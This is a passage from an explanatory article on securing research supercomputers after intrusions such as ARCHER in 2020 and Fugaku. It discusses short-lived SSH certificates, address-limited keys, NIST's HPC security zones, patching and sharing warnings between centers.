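A stolen SSH key works until someone removes the matching public key from every server that accepts it. Short-lived certificates make most of that work unnecessary. The user proves her identity, often through her university's login. A service the center trusts, called a certificate authority, then signs her public key together with her identity and an expiry time. When she connects, the server checks the signature and expiry time, and rejects her key if the certificate has expired. Standard SSH software already supports such certificates, according to GÉANT, the European research network.

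On 13 May 2020, someone at Isambard, a British regional supercomputer, suggested that Bath disable all SSH keys because the intruders were probably using them to spread. Davenport noted that this would cause "significant user friction". Isambard-AI, Isambard's successor for AI research, uses SSH certificates that last 12 hours, according to Isambard's documentation. Finland's CSC requires certificates, which last 24 hours, on its Roihu supercomputer but not on its other machines. WAYF, a Danish login service for universities, reports that certificate software it helped develop will become part of the shared access system for EuroHPC, the European Union's supercomputing program.

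The Fugaku case shows how short certificate lifetimes could help. RIKEN warned users almost 36 hours after it had blocked outside access. If the other institutions had accepted only 24-hour certificates, any certificate the intruder had copied would have expired almost 12 hours before the warning. The intruder could still have used a copied certificate before it expired.

An intruder who stays on a machine can also steal a new certificate each day if users keep their certificates and private keys there. Whoever takes over the certificate authority could create a valid certificate for any user, so the authority needs better protection than an ordinary server. A speaker at FOSDEM (2026), an open-source software conference, said that the center has the extra work of setting up the authority and that users need another program besides SSH.

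So far, the argument for certificates rests only on reasoning. It is strong for keys that people leave on machines for years, like those Phalanx2 collected in 2008, but much weaker against an intruder who is watching the user's machine when she logs in.

### Keys that work from only some addresses

A center can also tie a key to certain internet addresses, so that a stolen key won't work from anywhere else. The German group bwHPC now requires this for command keys. In the example given in bwHPC's *SSH Login Disabled Data Transfer*, a user registers her university's whole network, a block of 65,536 addresses. Users in Freiburg may have to register two ranges, because their computers have one address inside the university and another outside it.

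The Technical University of Dresden went further after its closure in 2020. It accepted SSH connections only from its campus network, so outside users had to use a VPN. It also blocked outgoing SSH connections to other computing centers. TU Dresden's *Security Restrictions* explains that direct SSH access between centers had been the "spreading vector". The ban on outgoing connections mainly protected other centers, since an intruder on Dresden's machines could no longer reach them directly. Users could still move data through separate transfer nodes.

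Limiting keys to certain network addresses would have made the 2020 attacks harder. A key restricted to a German university's network would not have worked from the Polish and Chinese networks that the intruders used. But it would still have worked from any compromised machine at that university, including the one where the intruder had found it. Address limits are a useful addition for programs that always run in the same place. Researchers who travel would mostly have to use a VPN, which needs its own strong login.

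### NIST's four zones

The main idea of NIST's two publications on HPC security is that operators can still keep an intruder who has got past the login away from the machines that control the cluster. The first, SP 800-223, became final in February 2024. It describes the four zones and their threats and is meant as "a conceptual guide, not a checklist of requirements". The second, SP 800-234, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (2026), is closer to a checklist. NIST published a draft in May 2025 and the final version on 4 May 2026.

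An overlay adapts a general list of security rules, which NIST calls controls, to a particular kind of system. The draft *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025) starts from the 287 controls NIST lists for systems that need moderate protection, adds one, and gives HPC-specific advice for 60 of the total. The final version also adapts 60. Its contributors include staff of US national laboratories, NASA and several universities, so people who run HPC systems helped write the advice.

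The draft sets out who should be able to log in to each zone. The last column gives a case in which an intruder reached that part of a system.

| Zone | Machines | Who may log in | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Login nodes, web portals, transfer nodes | Users and administrators | ARCHER, 2020 |
| Management | Scheduler, configuration and log servers | Administrators only | Fugaku, 2026 |
| Computing | Compute nodes | Administrators, and users on nodes the scheduler has assigned to them | Lengau, 2026 |
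| Data storage | File servers | Administrators only; users open files from other zones | San Diego, 2004 |

The draft would require MFA when someone enters the system and again when they change identity inside it, for example from an ordinary user to an administrator. Connections between nodes under the same identity would not need another code, so a job running on a thousand nodes would not have to authenticate on each one.

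### Separate routes for administrators

NIST's 2024 guide recommends several physically separate networks, including one for management that only administrators can reach, but it allows administrators to enter the management zone through the login nodes that everybody uses. The 2025 draft advises against this and recommends that administrators' and users' routes not overlap. The change makes sense because intruders have often installed trojaned SSH programs on login nodes. An administrator who reaches the management servers through a login node may expose the password to the whole cluster.

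Isambard-AI, whose second phase has 5,280 of Nvidia's combined processor and GPU chips, follows the zones in the NIST guide (Isambard-AI, 2024). Its planners gave administrators a completely separate way in, with accounts in Amazon's cloud and a VPN that requires MFA. They also planned to send logs to an off-site security center and to have an emergency switch that cuts the network. According to Isambard (2024), the priority was to limit how far an incident could spread and to keep a reliable record of it.

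Some evidence suggests that separating administrator access from user access helps. At San Diego, administrators needed a separate credential, which kept the intruder from running root commands on the machine that configured all the others. RIKEN's plan to separate public services from the management network should close the route the Fugaku intruder used, as long as nobody later connects the two networks.

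### Patching a machine that is always busy

Patching blocks a later step, an attacker's move from an ordinary account to root. In Nixon's experience, intruders at research sites almost always used known flaws or stolen root passwords, so prompt patching should stop many of them. San Diego shortened its patch cycle after 2004 and had no new root compromises, although it made other changes at the same time.

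A kernel patch usually requires a restart, which kills any job running on the node. Jobs waiting in the queue can start afterward, even if there are months of them. Staff therefore drain the machine first. They let running jobs finish and start only new ones that will end before the restart, so more and more nodes stand idle. At Bath, where a job could run for a week, Davenport says draining could take a week or more. If every job ran for the full week and their end times were evenly spread, the center would lose half its capacity during the drain, equivalent to three and a half days of full operation. Short jobs can use some of the idle nodes.

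Bath updated its cluster only about once a year. ARCHER's staff had limited full maintenance to one day a month, and Simpson and colleagues reported that users wanted even fewer interruptions. In the quarter of the break-in, ARCHER had no full maintenance, though staff did some work while the machine was running. There is no evidence that this let the intruders in.

Guo, Licata and colleagues accept in the draft that long jobs may outlast an organization's deadline for patches, and they leave centers to arrange "special handling". The draft mentions rolling upgrades as one method, in which the scheduler treats maintenance as another job and updates each node when it becomes free. Bath's new cluster has two sets of head nodes, so staff can update one while the other serves users. Login nodes are easier to patch quickly because they don't run long jobs. But compute nodes need patches too, because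 an intruder with a stolen account can submit a job that attacks one.

Installing every available patch would not have prevented every intrusion. Davenport suspects that the 2020 intruders used a flaw that had no patch, and RIKEN says the Fugaku intruder exploited settings.

### Monitoring without slowing the science

Guo and colleagues observe in the 2024 guide that users may value security only as long as it doesn't noticeably slow the machine. They advise centers to measure the slowdown from each security tool before deciding, as NERSC did with its altered SSH server.

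Other kinds of monitoring put more load on the system. A thousand nodes running the same job can record the same event a thousand times, and scanning a file system with petabytes of data can slow everyone's work. The draft overlay suggests removing duplicate records and logging the management zone in the most detail, followed by the access zone. Staff can inspect a copy of the network traffic so that the original flows at full speed. If many nodes are identical, scanning one for known flaws may be enough.

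These shortcuts are reasonable, but scanning one node won't reveal a miner on another, and compute nodes, where miners run, are near the bottom of the list of logging priorities. A center that follows the advice still needs to compare the load on its nodes with the scheduler's records, which are in the better-logged management zone.

### Users from everywhere

Research centers can't simply exclude outsiders. In *The Best Time to Rotate Your Credentials Is Now*, a talk to HPC specialists, Regéciová (2026) listed openness, high user turnover and complicated identity systems among the reasons attackers choose academic targets. High turnover is a risk because students who leave may forget accounts that still work.

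Centers have mostly kept outside users but changed how those users prove their identity. KIT's employees already had hardware tokens for other services, while users from elsewhere could use a phone app. ARCHER2 gave instructions for people without a personal smartphone. The draft overlay suggests that US agencies that normally require a government identity card accept other kinds of multi-factor authentication from outside researchers. In 2020, ARCHER's operator began asking users to confirm their details every year, which helps staff find and close inactive accounts.

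Dresden's campus-only rule burdened outsiders more, and the university acknowledged that the rule would disrupt convenient ways of working. None of these centers has shown how much research time its login rules took up. The closest to a measurement is the jump in routine account requests at ARCHER in May 2020, but that came from replacing everyone's credentials at once, not from everyday use of a second factor.

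### Warning the next center

A warning can stop an intruder from moving from one center to another if it arrives before the intruder does. After EGI's public report in May 2020, the Flemish centers canceled their users' old keys, but it isn't known whether this kept anyone out.

In Britain, warnings were slow and patchy. Davenport received a message from the National Cyber Security Centre through a mailing list for HPC staff on the evening of 15 May, four days after ARCHER closed. He forwarded it to his university's IT security manager, who would not otherwise have seen it. Davenport concluded that Britain needed to rethink its emergency communications. The draft overlay also warns that alerts about HPC systems may not circulate widely, and advises operators to subscribe to their vendors' channels.

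Centers are cautious about sharing warnings because a warning can reveal an investigation to the intruder or embarrass the victim. They tend to share with people they know. At a security workshop, EGI CSIRT (2026) asked how cooperation could grow beyond a circle of about 150 people, when the computing grid for CERN's Large Hadron Collider alone involves more than 170 institutes in over 42 countries. American universities have a similar exchange called REN-ISAC. Sharma and Krous proposed it in 2011 as a place to share information about stolen credentials.

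EGI SVG, the group that assesses software flaws for EGI, now sends its advisories to organizations outside the federation and has started to receive some from the Open Science Grid in the United States. EGI also checks its members for certain serious flaws, so it can see whether a site has acted on a warning. The group hopes it has prevented some incidents but says it can't count them, because it can't observe what would have happened without its work.
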